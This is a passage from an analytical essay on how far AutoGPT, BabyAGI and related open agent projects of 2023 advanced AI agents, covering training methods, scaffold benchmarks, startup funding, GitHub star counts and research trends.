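3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that task, b, and adjusts the model so that actions from better-than-average attempts become more likely and actions from worse ones less likely.

If π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability that the model gives to action aₜ when the context is cₜ, each attempt pushes the model's parameters in the direction

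Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that would raise the probability fastest. If two of eight attempts pass, b is 0.25, so every action in the successful attempts gets a weight of 0.75 and every action in the failures gets −0.25. Nobody has to say which actions were good. If the agent tends to read an error message and try something else in the successful attempts, but repeats the same command in the failures, training will gradually make the first habit more common. Planning can improve in the same way, because an agent that finds the right file early is more likely to finish.

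This method is crude on long tasks. If one mistake ruins an attempt, forty sensible steps around it get the same negative weight as the mistake. *SWE-TRACE*, part of a line of work on this problem, uses process reward models, which score the steps along the way as well as the result. The method also fails when no attempt succeeds, because every weight is then zero and the model learns nothing. A model has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can improve it, so GPT-4's failure rate may have limited how early anyone could start.

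Error recovery has a large effect on long tasks. If an agent makes a serious mistake on 5% of its steps and never recovers, it will finish a 50-step task only 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If it notices and repairs four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and it finishes 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). These percentages are invented, but they show how a model could become useful without making fewer mistakes.

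Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in their agents' logs. On two of the three tests they examined, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. Agents that corrected a mistake partway through were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed, and those that checked their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. These correlations fit the idea that good agents are good at recovering from mistakes, though mistakes may also be easier to fix on easier tasks.

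AutoGPT's developers had tried to get the same behaviour by prompting for it, but in the run that Xiao printed, GPT-4 filled in the required self-criticism as "None". A prompt can make a model write something under a heading, but it can't give the model a skill it didn't learn in training. Training models in that skill is probably the main reason why a loop that disappointed people in 2023 worked well two years later.

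It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from this training, because laboratories also made models larger, improved their data and extended their context windows, and outsiders can't test those changes separately. Letting a model reason longer when it is used isn't a reliable substitute for any of them. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and test, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21.

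### Large scaffold gaps in 2026

People who think scaffolds still matter can cite results from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by exploring them. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test and calls scaffolds "harnesses".

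In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it selects as it works through an environment. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The Provider Adapter's result was better and also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

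The two gains interact, as results from an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show. Sol had scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction had tripled Sol's score. If OpenAI started from about 7.8%, Sol reached roughly 23%.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction | Gain from the scaffold |
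|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 23% | about 16 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gain from the model | 55 points | about 77 points | |

OpenAI and ARC Prize ran their tests separately, so the estimate for Sol is rough. But the results fit a plausible pattern in which the scaffold helps a lot, the model helps more, and the same scaffold adds more points with the stronger model. The smaller gain with the weaker model is evidence against a large effect from scaffolds in 2023, when the model was far weaker than either of these.

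ARC-AGI-3 also shows that hobbyists can no longer build some scaffold improvements. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize describes as opaque. Outside developers can pass this reasoning back to the model but can't read it. They can turn the feature on, but only OpenAI could have built it. In 2023, anyone who used the API could see and rearrange everything in AutoGPT's prompts.

Other comparisons find much smaller gaps, at least in accuracy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (timed on skilled people) that the model can complete half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial scaffolds with the simpler ones METR normally uses. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data to see how far chance could explain the differences.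 Claude Code beat a ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5% of them with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, METR developed its own scaffolds with tasks like these in mind, so the comparison may favor them.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens as others per task solved.

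The evidence against this picture comes from SWE-Bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's models did consistently better in Codex than in a plain scaffold with only a command line. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in the plain scaffold. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 52.1% and 37.4%, and the gap for the older GPT-5 was larger, at 25%. So a scaffold can make up for some of a weak model's shortcomings. The models may also have done worse in the plain scaffold because OpenAI had trained them with Codex's tools. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored 56.7% in the plain scaffold, more than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

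General-purpose scaffolds still tend to do worse than specialised ones. Kapoor and colleagues compared a generalist scaffold with ones built for a particular test, using the same models. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing scientific papers. AutoGPT was extremely general, so this would have put it at a disadvantage with any model.

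### Which scaffold ideas lasted

Later agents still use AutoGPT's loop, which came from ReAct. mini-SWE-agent, for example, runs the same loop with a shell in place of AutoGPT's list of commands. Later agents also let the model run code, though AutoGPT was not the first program to do that either.

Memory remained a problem, but developers changed how they dealt with it. AutoGPT and BabyAGI used a searchable store, while SWE-agent shortened old observations and the scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 keep notes, reasoning or a compacted conversation. The open agent projects made the problem well known, but anyone who ran a long task on GPT-4 would soon have hit the same limit. Mini-SWE-agent has neither AutoGPT's compulsory self-criticism nor its list of up to five goals.

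BabyAGI's task list is the best candidate for a lasting idea that began with the open agent projects. Claude Code also has the model write a to-do list and update it during a long job. BabyAGI used separate prompts to create and order tasks, whereas Claude Code lets the model decide when to change the list. The idea may not have come from BabyAGI, since a to-do list is an obvious aid for a model that loses track of its work. It is also unclear how much the list helps, because METR could not distinguish Claude Code's results from those of a ReAct loop.

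AutoGPT's most traceable contribution to later agents was to how researchers measure them. Swift, from AutoGPT, helped write the GAIA benchmark, which Kapoor's team was still using in 2025 to compare new models. The other five authors were from Meta and Hugging Face, so a similar benchmark would probably have appeared without him.

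## Effects on investment and new companies

Investors pay for what a team might build next, so a program that fails at most of its tasks can still lead to a new company. At least two funded start-ups grew directly out of the open agent projects and their imitators: AutoGPT's own company and Reworkd, whose founders made AgentGPT. Together they raised about $16 million, which is very little by the standards of AI investment. Lovable, a Swedish company that has raised more than $500 million, is linked more loosely, through an open-source coding program its founder released in June 2023. Funding for agent companies also rose enormously after spring 2023, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush into AI just before AutoGPT appeared, and their effects can't be separated from AutoGPT's in the totals.

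A new company can get its founder, code or first users from an older project. It may also benefit without any such link, if investors who had heard of AutoGPT were more willing to back anything called an agent. How much the projects sped up agentic AI also depends on what the founders and investors would have done without them. Venture capital firms raise funds of a fixed size and have to invest them, so if the money invested in AutoGPT hadn't gone there, most of it would have gone to another start-up, quite possibly another AI company.

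### AutoGPT and Reworkd

Richards built a company around AutoGPT in 2023 and hired most of the people who maintained the code, according to AI Engineer, a directory for software engineers. The company reportedly raised $12 million, and the news came out in October, about six months after AutoGPT's release. By then, users had been complaining for months that AutoGPT rarely finished anything. *AutoGPT*, a page on the venture capital firm Redpoint's site, confirms that Redpoint backed the company at the seed stage in 2023 but doesn't give the amount. Redpoint was presumably investing in the team, its following and whatever they might build with better models.

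The company's current product differs from the 2023 program. Customers build an agent from blocks, which can connect to an outside service, call a model, run a script or apply a fixed rule about what happens next. They pay for a plan and for their agents' usage, or run the software on their own machines. The original program is still available as AutoGPT Classic. The company's founder, name and many of its maintainers came from the viral project, but its product is closer to the constrained agents that Chase said businesses wanted.

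Nakajima was already an investor, and he didn't turn BabyAGI into a company.

Reworkd's founders tried to sell a general agent and gave up. AgentGPT, their browser-based version, had more than 100,000 daily users within a week, according to TheNote's *After AgentGPT's success, Reworkd pivots to web-scraping AI agents*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. That won them a place in the summer 2023 group at Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and advises very young companies. In July, BetaKit's *YC-backed Reworkd secures $1.65 million CAD to build AI agents* reported that they had raised US$1.25 million from Panache Ventures and Y Combinator. At that point they planned to build an agent platform, and one founder spoke of "huge interest on the business front".

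*Reworkd Raises $1.25M in Pre-Seed Funding* (Shrestha, 2023), the company's own announcement of the same round, describes a different business. Shrestha, the chief executive, wrote that a general-purpose agent wasn't feasible with the models available. After months of customer calls, he wrote, the team had found a narrower need among companies that wanted to collect data from hundreds or thousands of websites without writing and repairing a separate script for each. Reworkd would have a language model write and maintain those scripts, and people would check the results. BetaKit reported the older plan, so Shrestha probably rewrote the announcement after the company changed its plan.

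Reworkd raised a further $2.75 million a year later. *Reworkd Raises Seed Round, Bringing Total Funding to $4M+* (Shrestha, 2024) lists Nat Friedman among the investors. Friedman had released his own browser agent, NatBot, in 2022, so his interest in the idea predated AutoGPT. Reworkd announced that it would close the product on 6 February 2025.

Reworkd's founders got their reputation, their early users and their place at Y Combinator from the agent wave of spring 2023. Their web-scraping product probably used little of AgentGPT's code, but they had found the need for it by talking to AgentGPT's users. However, Y Combinator takes a limited number of companies at a time, so without AgentGPT another start-up would probably have had Reworkd's place.

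### Lovable

Lovable, which lets people who can't program build a website or an app by describing it in a chat, had raised half a billion dollars by the end of 2025. *Which startups have raised the most funding in the agentic AI market?*, a ranking by the vendor New Market Pitch, lists only a handful of agent companies that have raised more. Among companies of that size, Lovable has the clearest origin in the open-source coding agents of 2023.

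The company Lovable grew out of GPT-Engineer, which Anton Osika wrote as a side project over a weekend, according to 20VC's *Anton Osika, Co-Founder and CEO @ Lovable*, a podcast interview summarised on Lovable's site. The user described a program in a text file, and the model generated questions about anything unclear and then wrote all the files. GPT-Engineer became popular on GitHub in June 2023, about ten weeks after AutoGPT. Osika founded the company with Fabian Hedin in November 2023, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. They first sold a hosted version under the GPT Engineer name and relaunched it as Lovable in November 2024.

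Lovable grew quickly after the relaunch. According to the podcast Masters of Scale's profile *Anton Osika*, it passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) in eight months. In July 2025 it raised $200 million at a $1.8 billion valuation in a round led by Accel, and in December it raised another $330 million at a $6.6 billion valuation.

Osika is the clearest link between GPT-Engineer and Lovable. The code matters less, because GPT-Engineer was a small command-line tool, and a service that builds, runs and hosts web applications must have needed mostly new software. Buteau, in *Lessons from Anton Osika*, a set of notes on Osika's interviews, says that people who had liked GPT-Engineer gave Lovable an audience when it launched. Sacra's *Open Source Fueled Lovable's Growth* likewise argues that open source earned the company developers' trust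 before it had anything to sell. Such an audience is very useful to a new company with several close competitors.

Osika's career is a good reason to think Lovable would have existed anyway. He had been a particle physicist at CERN, and in 2017 he became the first hire at Sana, a business AI company. In 2020 he joined Depict, which builds AI product recommendations for online shops, as a co-founder and chief technology officer. Contrary Research reports that Depict raised $20 million. Someone with that record was likely to start another AI company once GPT-4 could write working code, even if his weekend project had not gone viral.

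The market would also have produced something very similar to Lovable without GPT-Engineer. StackBlitz released Bolt.new, which builds apps from a description as Lovable does, in October 2024, a month before Lovable's relaunch. Bolt.new did not come from a comparable open agent project, and StackBlitz had been waiting for better models. Lovable relaunched seventeen months after GPT-Engineer became popular, and much of that delay was probably because it needed better models too. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue in about 12 months, by Sacra's figures, and did not grow out of GPT-Engineer or a similar project.

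This argument is stronger for the product than for the company. If GPT-Engineer had never existed, people could still have built apps by chatting in late 2024, though they might have waited a few weeks longer for the best version. It is much less certain that Osika would have had one of the leading services, because launching to an existing audience can determine which of several similar products wins.

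AutoGPT may not have been essential to GPT-Engineer, even if GPT-Engineer was essential to Lovable. Osika released GPT-Engineer after the craze had begun, to much the same public, so the craze probably helped it spread. But GPT-Engineer had one specific job and asked the user questions, while AutoGPT was supposed to work alone. If there is a 40% chance that GPT-Engineer would have stayed obscure without the earlier projects, and a 40% chance that Lovable would then not have become a major company, the chance that Lovable depended on AutoGPT and BabyAGI is 16%. Both numbers are guesses, but crediting all of Lovable to the open agent projects requires putting both near 100%.

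### Framework companies

LangChain gained from the excitement about agents, but its first investors had committed earlier. Benchmark's $10 million seed investment became public on 4 April 2023, five days after Richards posted AutoGPT's code. Such deals take weeks to agree, so AutoGPT can't have been the reason. About a week later, the press reported that Sequoia Capital was investing at least $20 million more, at a valuation of at least $200 million. By then AutoGPT was the most talked-about program on GitHub, and it may have made Sequoia move faster or pay more. LangChain didn't announce that round, which came to $25 million, until February 2024. It raised another $125 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

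LangChain gives its framework away and charges for services to test, monitor and host agents. Its founder started the framework before the open agent projects appeared, but some users came to it because they had tried AutoGPT and wanted something more controllable. Bringing users to LangChain may have been the projects' largest commercial effect, but its customers also included people building chatbots over their own documents, and nobody has published a breakdown of the two groups.

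Sequoia's stake is also a reason for caution about its articles and interviews on agents, because Sequoia and Chase both gain if developers believe that AutoGPT had the right idea but lacked a good framework.

João Moura released CrewAI as open source in late 2023. It lets a developer give several agents different roles and have them work together. Its design resembles CAMEL's more than AutoGPT's, and its early versions used LangChain's code. AutoGPT probably helped CrewAI mainly by creating a market of developers who already knew what an agent was. CrewAI now sells a platform on which companies build and manage teams of agents. NeuronFeed, a site that tracks start-ups, puts its funding at $18 million.

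Academic research also led to framework companies. Letta, which develops memory systems for AI, grew out of MemGPT, a 2023 project at the University of California, Berkeley, that let a model move information in and out of its context window. Letta raised $10 million in seed funding in September 2024 (Garfinkle, 2024, *For AI agent startups, deal count is up 81.4% year over year*, Fortune newsletter).

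### Agent companies with other origins

Adept is the best comparison because it raised its money before AutoGPT existed. It was building a model to operate office software from typed instructions. New Market Pitch lists a $350 million round in March 2023, which was reported about two weeks before Richards published AutoGPT's code. The round was almost 30 times what AutoGPT raised in October.

Adept also shows the limits of early funding. It had raised $415 million and had a specialist team, but it had never had a widely used product when Amazon hired its founders and much of its team and licensed its technology in June 2024. If Adept couldn't build a reliable agent by then, an extra $12 million for AutoGPT is unlikely to have brought one much closer.

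Other companies had mixed origins. Hasan Sukkar founded 11x, which sells "digital workers" for sales teams, in 2022, according to the company's press release (11x, 2024). It raised $24 million in September 2024 in a round that Benchmark led. Parcha, whose founders came from the financial company Brex, raised $5 million in August 2023 before it had any revenue, according to Mathews (2023), in *Former Brex duo raises $5 million for new, pre-revenue A.I. agent startup*. The founders' old jobs naturally led them to the idea of automating work at financial companies, but a start-up that called its product an agent may well have found investors more receptive in August 2023 than in February.

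Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is an imperfect comparison. It was valued at $2 billion by April 2024, a month after it first showed Devin, and raised $400 million at a $10.2 billion valuation in September 2025. Its founders were competitive programmers with no known part in the open agent projects. But they started work after the craze, so AutoGPT could have given them the idea or the confidence that customers wanted it. That possibility can be ruled out only for companies funded before April 2023.

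| Company | What came from the open agent projects | Money raised | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | Founder, name, maintainers | $12 million | A platform for building agents from blocks |
| Reworkd | Founders' reputation, early users | About $4 million | Data collection from websites, until February 2025 |
| Lovable | Possibly some of GPT-Engineer's popularity | More than $500 million | Apps built from a chat |
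| LangChain | Some users, possibly a faster second round | About $160 million | Testing, monitoring and hosting for agents |
| CrewAI | Possibly a readier market | $18 million | A platform for teams of agents |
| Adept | Nothing | $415 million | Amazon licensed its technology in 2024 |
| Cognition | Nothing known | More than $500 million | A coding agent and a code editor |

### How much money agent companies raised

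Data providers give very different totals because they define an agent company differently. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the agentic AI market?* (2026) uses the strictest published definition. It counts "pure-play" companies, whose main product turns a user's goal into a series of steps and carries them out, and includes only equity rounds of at least $300,000 whose size is public. Prosus (2025), a technology investor that worked with the data company Dealroom, counts autonomous systems that make independent decisions, learn and take responsibility for whole tasks.

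PitchBook uses a much wider category. Garfinkle reports that its "LLM agent" companies included OpenAI and Cohere, which mainly develop models, and the legal AI company Harvey. PitchBook's later figure comes from a note on agentic AI that circulates under a Chinese title, *代理型人工智能*. It covers companies whose software carries out whole workflows, which may not match the earlier category. CB Insights, another data company, reported a 2024 total in *The AI agent market map* that was nearly three times that of 2023, which implies about $1.3 billion for 2023.

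NeuronFeed's *Best AI Agents Tools* (2026) is the only one of these sources with a funding figure for every year from 2022 to 2026, but it is also the least reliable. It gives no clear definition of an agent start-up, and it counts the data company Databricks and the Chinese model developer DeepSeek as examples. Its figures are useful for little beyond showing the general direction of funding.

| Provider | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
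|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Market Pitch | | | $1.5 billion | $2.9 billion | |
| CB Insights | | about $1.3 billion | $3.8 billion | | |
| Prosus and Dealroom | | | | $6.7 billion (forecast) | |
| PitchBook | | | $8.2 billion (12 months to about September) | $24.2 billion | |
| NeuronFeed | $0.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $26.9 billion | $48.1 billion | $42.3 billion (part of the year) |

The highest total given for investment in agent companies in 2024 is about 18 times the lowest. Including or excluding a single company can also reverse a trend. PitchBook's total of $8.2 billion was 27.2% lower than its total for the previous 12 months, which implies that agent companies raised about $11.3 billion in the year that included AutoGPT's release. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 would explain nearly all of that if PitchBook counted it. So the apparent fall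 doesn't show that investors lost interest after AutoGPT disappointed people.

The number of deals is more informative, because a deal with OpenAI counts the same as one with a two-person start-up. PitchBook counted 156 deals in those 12 months, up 81.4% from about 86 the year before. The median deal grew to about $3 million. Y Combinator was the most frequent investor in the category, with 38 companies over the years. This pattern would be expected if the open agent projects had encouraged small new companies, but also if GPT-4 had.

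Lovable raised $530 million in its two large rounds of 2025. By PitchBook's count, agent companies raised about $66 million a day that year, so Lovable's total equals about eight days of investment in agent companies. It equals 29 days by the Prosus forecast and 67 days by New Market Pitch's strict count. These figures measure acceleration only if Lovable would not exist without the open agent projects and its investors would otherwise have put nothing into agents. If the projects get a more plausible share of the credit, such as the 16% above, the largest figure falls to 11 days. Including AutoGPT and Reworkd would add at most a few days.

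This calculation leaves out indirect effects. If investors came to see agents as the next big market because of AutoGPT, the project could have led to far more investment than its own company raised. Testing this would require looking for an extra rise in total investment after April 2023.

### Why a rise after April 2023 proves little

AutoGPT's effect on investment can't be worked out from the size of the jump in funding, because yearly and even quarterly figures put its release in the same period as other major AI events, or in a neighbouring one. Investors who backed agent start-ups in the summer of 2023 had seen ChatGPT become a sensation over the winter and Microsoft make its deal with OpenAI in January. GPT-4, plugins and cheaper access to the ChatGPT model all came in March, and AutoGPT arrived at the end of that month.

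The OECD estimates that venture funding for generative AI companies grew from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023. Total venture investment in AI fell over the same period, from $113.5 billion to $95.8 billion, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2025 AI VC Trends* (2025). Investors were moving money from older kinds of AI to newer ones, and agent companies would have gained from that even if AutoGPT had never gone viral.

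NeuronFeed's funding total for agent companies grew 6.8-fold, from $880.5 million to $6.0 billion, while funding for generative AI as a whole grew 5.5-fold. At that slower rate, agent companies would have raised $4.8 billion, $1.2 billion less than they did. Inflection's $1.3 billion round in June 2023 could by itself account for the difference. The figures for agent companies and for generative AI also come from sources that define their categories differently, so the difference may mean nothing.

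Even with better data, comparing investment in agents with investment in other generative AI wouldn't fully separate AutoGPT's effect from GPT-4's. GPT-4 should have raised investment in agents more, because an agent had to complete dozens of steps without a serious mistake, while a writing assistant could work well enough with GPT-3.5. Subtracting the growth in other generative AI investment from the growth in agent investment would therefore count that difference as an effect of AutoGPT.

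Companies also changed how they described themselves, and AutoGPT may well have helped make the word "agent" fashionable. CB Insights' *The year of AI agents* (2025) reports more than 500 agent start-ups founded since 2023. Some of these would have called themselves automation or chatbot companies a few years earlier, and a database that classifies companies by their current descriptions will count their old funding rounds as agent funding.

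Most of the money also came late. The $24.2 billion that PitchBook counted for 2025 was just under 73% of its total for the previous ten years. In Europe, agent start-ups raised €2.4 billion in the first seven and a half months of 2025, compared with €2 billion in all of 2024, according to Sifted's *The most active AI agent investors of 2025* (2025). By then most people had stopped using AutoGPT, while agents that ran on newer models had paying customers. The excitement of 2023 may have had a delayed effect, since some of the companies that raised large rounds in 2025 began in 2023. But the newer agents' revenue is a simpler explanation for investors' interest than a program that had failed two years earlier.

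### What research on open source and start-ups suggests

Economists have found convincing evidence that open-source activity can lead to new companies. In 2019, Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School studied a French policy of 2012 that told government agencies to favour open-source software. He used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one place with the change in similar places that had no such policy:

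effect = (France after − France before) − (other EU countries after − other EU countries before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries alike, such as a general boom in technology. Nagle estimated that the policy produced up to about 600,000 extra open-source contributions a year from France and raised the number of new IT start-ups there by 9% to 18% a year.

Some of the reasons for this could apply to AutoGPT. Free code makes a company cheaper to start, and people who contribute to a public project learn skills and meet possible co-founders. AutoGPT hired its maintainers through its public project, and Osika learned from GPT-Engineer that people wanted what he was making.

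The French case differs from 2023 in other ways. The policy created customers, because agencies that adopted open-source software needed companies to install and support it. It also lasted for years and covered mature software that a start-up could put straight into a product, whereas AutoGPT was popular for a few months and didn't work well. Some of the French start-ups may have taken business from companies elsewhere in Europe, which would be a gain for France but wouldn't speed up the field as a whole. Researchers can't use the same study design for AutoGPT, because programmers in every country could download it on the same day.

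The French result still gives a sense of scale. The number of deals was growing by 81.4% a year, a pace at which the number of new agent companies would have grown by 9% in about 53 days and by 18% in about 101 days. If the open agent projects raised that number by the same 9% to 18% as the French policy, they brought the growth in agent start-ups forward by two to three months. That would be an effect as large as a successful national policy's. AutoGPT's effect was probably smaller because it lacked the policy's customers and usable software, although it was better known.

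## Effects on developers' attention and on research

AutoGPT drew a lot of attention, collecting 100,000 stars on GitHub in about three weeks. Few of the people who noticed it started a company, but some could have advanced agents by writing code or doing research. However, it is hard to find work on agents that would not have happened without AutoGPT. Research on agents was already growing quickly when AutoGPT came out, and it continued after most people had stopped running the program.

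### AutoGPT on GitHub

GitHub users star a project by clicking a button, to show appreciation or to find it again later. AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April 2023, 22 days after Richards published the code. Sequoia Capital pointed out that this was more than Kubernetes or Node.js had, two projects that much of the software industry depends on. BabyAGI had 12,000 at about the same time. The later figures below come from Star History and Trendshift, two sites that track GitHub projects.

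| Date | Stars | Forks | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2023 (Sequoia Capital) | just over 100,000 | | |
| Autumn 2026 (Star History) | 187,900 | 45,900 | 868 |
| Autumn 2026 (Trendshift) | 188,200 | 46,800 | 817 |

AutoGPT gained more than half of its stars in its first 22 days, at about 4,500 a day. In the autumn of 2026 it was gaining about 14 a day.

Forks and contributors are better evidence of work. A fork is a user's own copy of the code. Developers usually make one before they propose a change, but many people make one just to try the program. Contributors are people whose changes the project has accepted. AutoGPT has more than 800, or about one for every 220 stars. That total covers three and a half years, including the time since Richards hired maintainers. It leaves out people whose proposals were never accepted, and in 2023 the project had thousands of proposed changes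 that it couldn't test.

By late 2026, few people were discovering AutoGPT, but its developers were changing the code often. In the 61 days from 28 September 2026, Trendshift counted 826 new stars and 1,412 accepted changes, or about 23 changes a day. Most of those changes presumably went into the company's newer platform, so they are not evidence of continuing work on the 2023 program.

Package downloads often measure the use of libraries such as LangChain better than stars do. But people generally ran AutoGPT from a copy of its repository, so PyPI download counts would miss that use.

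Projects built on AutoGPT are also hard to count. RepositoryStats' *Statistics for topic autogpt* found the "autogpt" label on 76 of the 605,145 GitHub projects it tracked. Developers choose these labels and use them loosely. For example, one of the 76 is an app that sends the same question to more than ten chatbots. The count also leaves out projects that borrowed from AutoGPT but don't carry the label.

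LangChain is a clear case of such borrowing. Its *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* describes rebuilding parts of AutoGPT and BabyAGI in the LangChain framework, which made it easy to swap one company's model for another's. LangChain's developers thought the two projects were new mainly because they pursued long-term objectives, which required new planning techniques and a different use of memory. Developers who never ran AutoGPT could encounter these ideas through LangChain.

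### Interest, use and purchased stars

Someone could star AutoGPT after watching a video, without installing anything or paying OpenAI, so stars measure interest. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that stars correlate only moderately with actual use and are a poor guide to whether a project will last.

People can also buy stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two signs of bought stars. One is an account that stars a single project, does almost nothing else and then goes quiet. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more projects, with at least half the group starring each project within 30 days. They found about 6 million suspected fake stars among the 326 million in the records.

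Innocent users can fit these patterns too, and fake accounts seem to star popular projects to look normal. The researchers therefore suspected a project of running a campaign only if more than 10% of all its stars were fake and, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 fake stars that made up over half of that month's total. They found 18,617 such projects, 90% of which GitHub or their owners had already deleted. Most seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among the projects still online, AI was the largest category after spam and malware.

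Most of AutoGPT's early stars were probably real. Fake-star campaigns were far rarer in 2023 than in 2024, and the suspected campaigns averaged about 205 stars each. Faking even a tenth of AutoGPT's first 100,000 stars would have taken a campaign almost 50 times the average size. He et al. avoided naming individual projects unless they were obviously malicious, so their study can't directly show that AutoGPT's stars were real. But the many complaints from people who had run AutoGPT also suggest real interest.

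Real stars attract more real stars. In the projects that He and colleagues analysed, a 1% increase in real stars in one month was associated with a 0.36% increase in the next. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling one month's stars would raise the next month's by about 29%. A small early lead can therefore grow into a large one. AutoGPT had about eight times as many stars as BabyAGI in April 2023, but that doesn't mean it was eight times as appealing. Without AutoGPT, a similar program might have collected many of those stars.

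GitHub stars may also help projects attract investment. Hao He and colleagues cite reports that start-ups buy stars because venture capitalists treat them as a sign of a viable product. AutoGPT's stars may have helped it raise $12 million, even though they were poor evidence of how many people used it.

### Agent papers before and after April 2023

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma et al., 2023), by researchers at Renmin University of China, plots the cumulative number of papers in the field from January 2021 to August 2023. It also includes a table dating 31 systems, which allows a rough comparison of the pace before and after AutoGPT.

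| Period | Systems | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to December 2022 | 6 | 0.5 |
| January to March 2023 | 7 | 2.3 |
| April 2023 | 7, including AutoGPT | 7 |
| May to August 2023 | 11 | 2.8 |

The pace of new agent systems had already risen about fivefold before AutoGPT could have influenced anyone. Most of April's systems, such as Generative Agents, were probably under way before Richards published AutoGPT's code, and so were not responses to it despite the timing.

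From May onwards, researchers had more time to react, yet the pace was only slightly higher than in the first quarter. Wang and colleagues list about two more systems for those four months than the nine or so expected at the earlier pace. Even if AutoGPT was responsible for both, they amount to roughly three weeks of research. A difference of two could easily be chance, and GPT-4 would explain it at least as well as AutoGPT. But Wang and colleagues chose which systems to list and may have missed some of the newest, so a complete count could show a steeper rise.

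Research on agents that write code did jump in 2023. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review, found no peer-reviewed studies from 2022 and 11 from 2023. But, as with investment, yearly totals don't show how much of the increase was due to AutoGPT and how much to GPT-4.

Citations could show whether researchers drew on the open agent projects, but a simple count would favour ReAct. Neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI came with an ordinary research paper, so someone who took an idea from them could easily leave them out of the references. Comparing what researchers used each system to explain is more useful. Wang and colleagues describe seven systems that revise their plans in response to their surroundings, starting with ReAct. They don't include AutoGPT there or among their examples of memory. Their table lists AutoGPT as having short-term and long-term memory,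 planning with feedback and using tools, but omits BabyAGI.

### What Weng took from the open projects

Weng wrote her overview in June 2023, while AutoGPT was still famous. She worked at OpenAI, so the open projects might have influenced a laboratory through readers like her. She called AutoGPT, BabyAGI and GPT-Engineer "inspiring examples", but she took nearly all her techniques from research papers. Her section on planning covers ReAct, Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and chooses between them. Her section on tool use relies on MRKL, Toolformer and HuggingGPT, and gives OpenAI's plugins and function calling as practical examples.

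Her case studies also came from research. One was ChemCrow, which gave a model 13 chemistry tools. Its developers built it with LangChain and told the model to follow ReAct's format of thought, action and observation. Weng covered AutoGPT and GPT-Engineer last, as proofs of concept, and quoted their prompts at length.

She credited AutoGPT with drawing attention to the possibility of autonomous agents run by a language model. She also learned from its faults, noticing that much of its code dealt with parsing, which means checking the model's replies and extracting the command from them. One of the three general limitations she listed at the end was that models make formatting errors and sometimes refuse instructions, which is why so much of the code in agent demos handles parsing. The open projects gave her a good illustration of this problem, but OpenAI had released function calling ten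 days earlier to deal with part of it.

The craze may have had more influence on readers new to agents. In April 2023, *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) listed AutoGPT first among nine entries. Five of the others were research papers, including ReAct and Toolformer, so a programmer looking for AutoGPT could find a better-tested design on the same page. The craze could plausibly have sped up later work in this way, though it is impossible to tell how many people followed such links.

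### Disappointment in late 2023

Chase remembered a lull in interest from late summer 2023 until early 2024, and most people had abandoned AutoGPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023. If disappointment had also reduced work on agents, developers should have made fewer changes to agent software generally, and fewer papers should have appeared some months later.

SuperAGI, an open-source framework for building autonomous agents, fits that pattern very well. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports a sharp spike in its commits (saved changes to the code) in mid-2023 and minimal activity afterwards. The study measures unevenness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. SuperAGI's was 456%, about as uneven as if its developers had done all their work in one of 22 equal periods, since the coefficient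 for one period out of n is √(n − 1).

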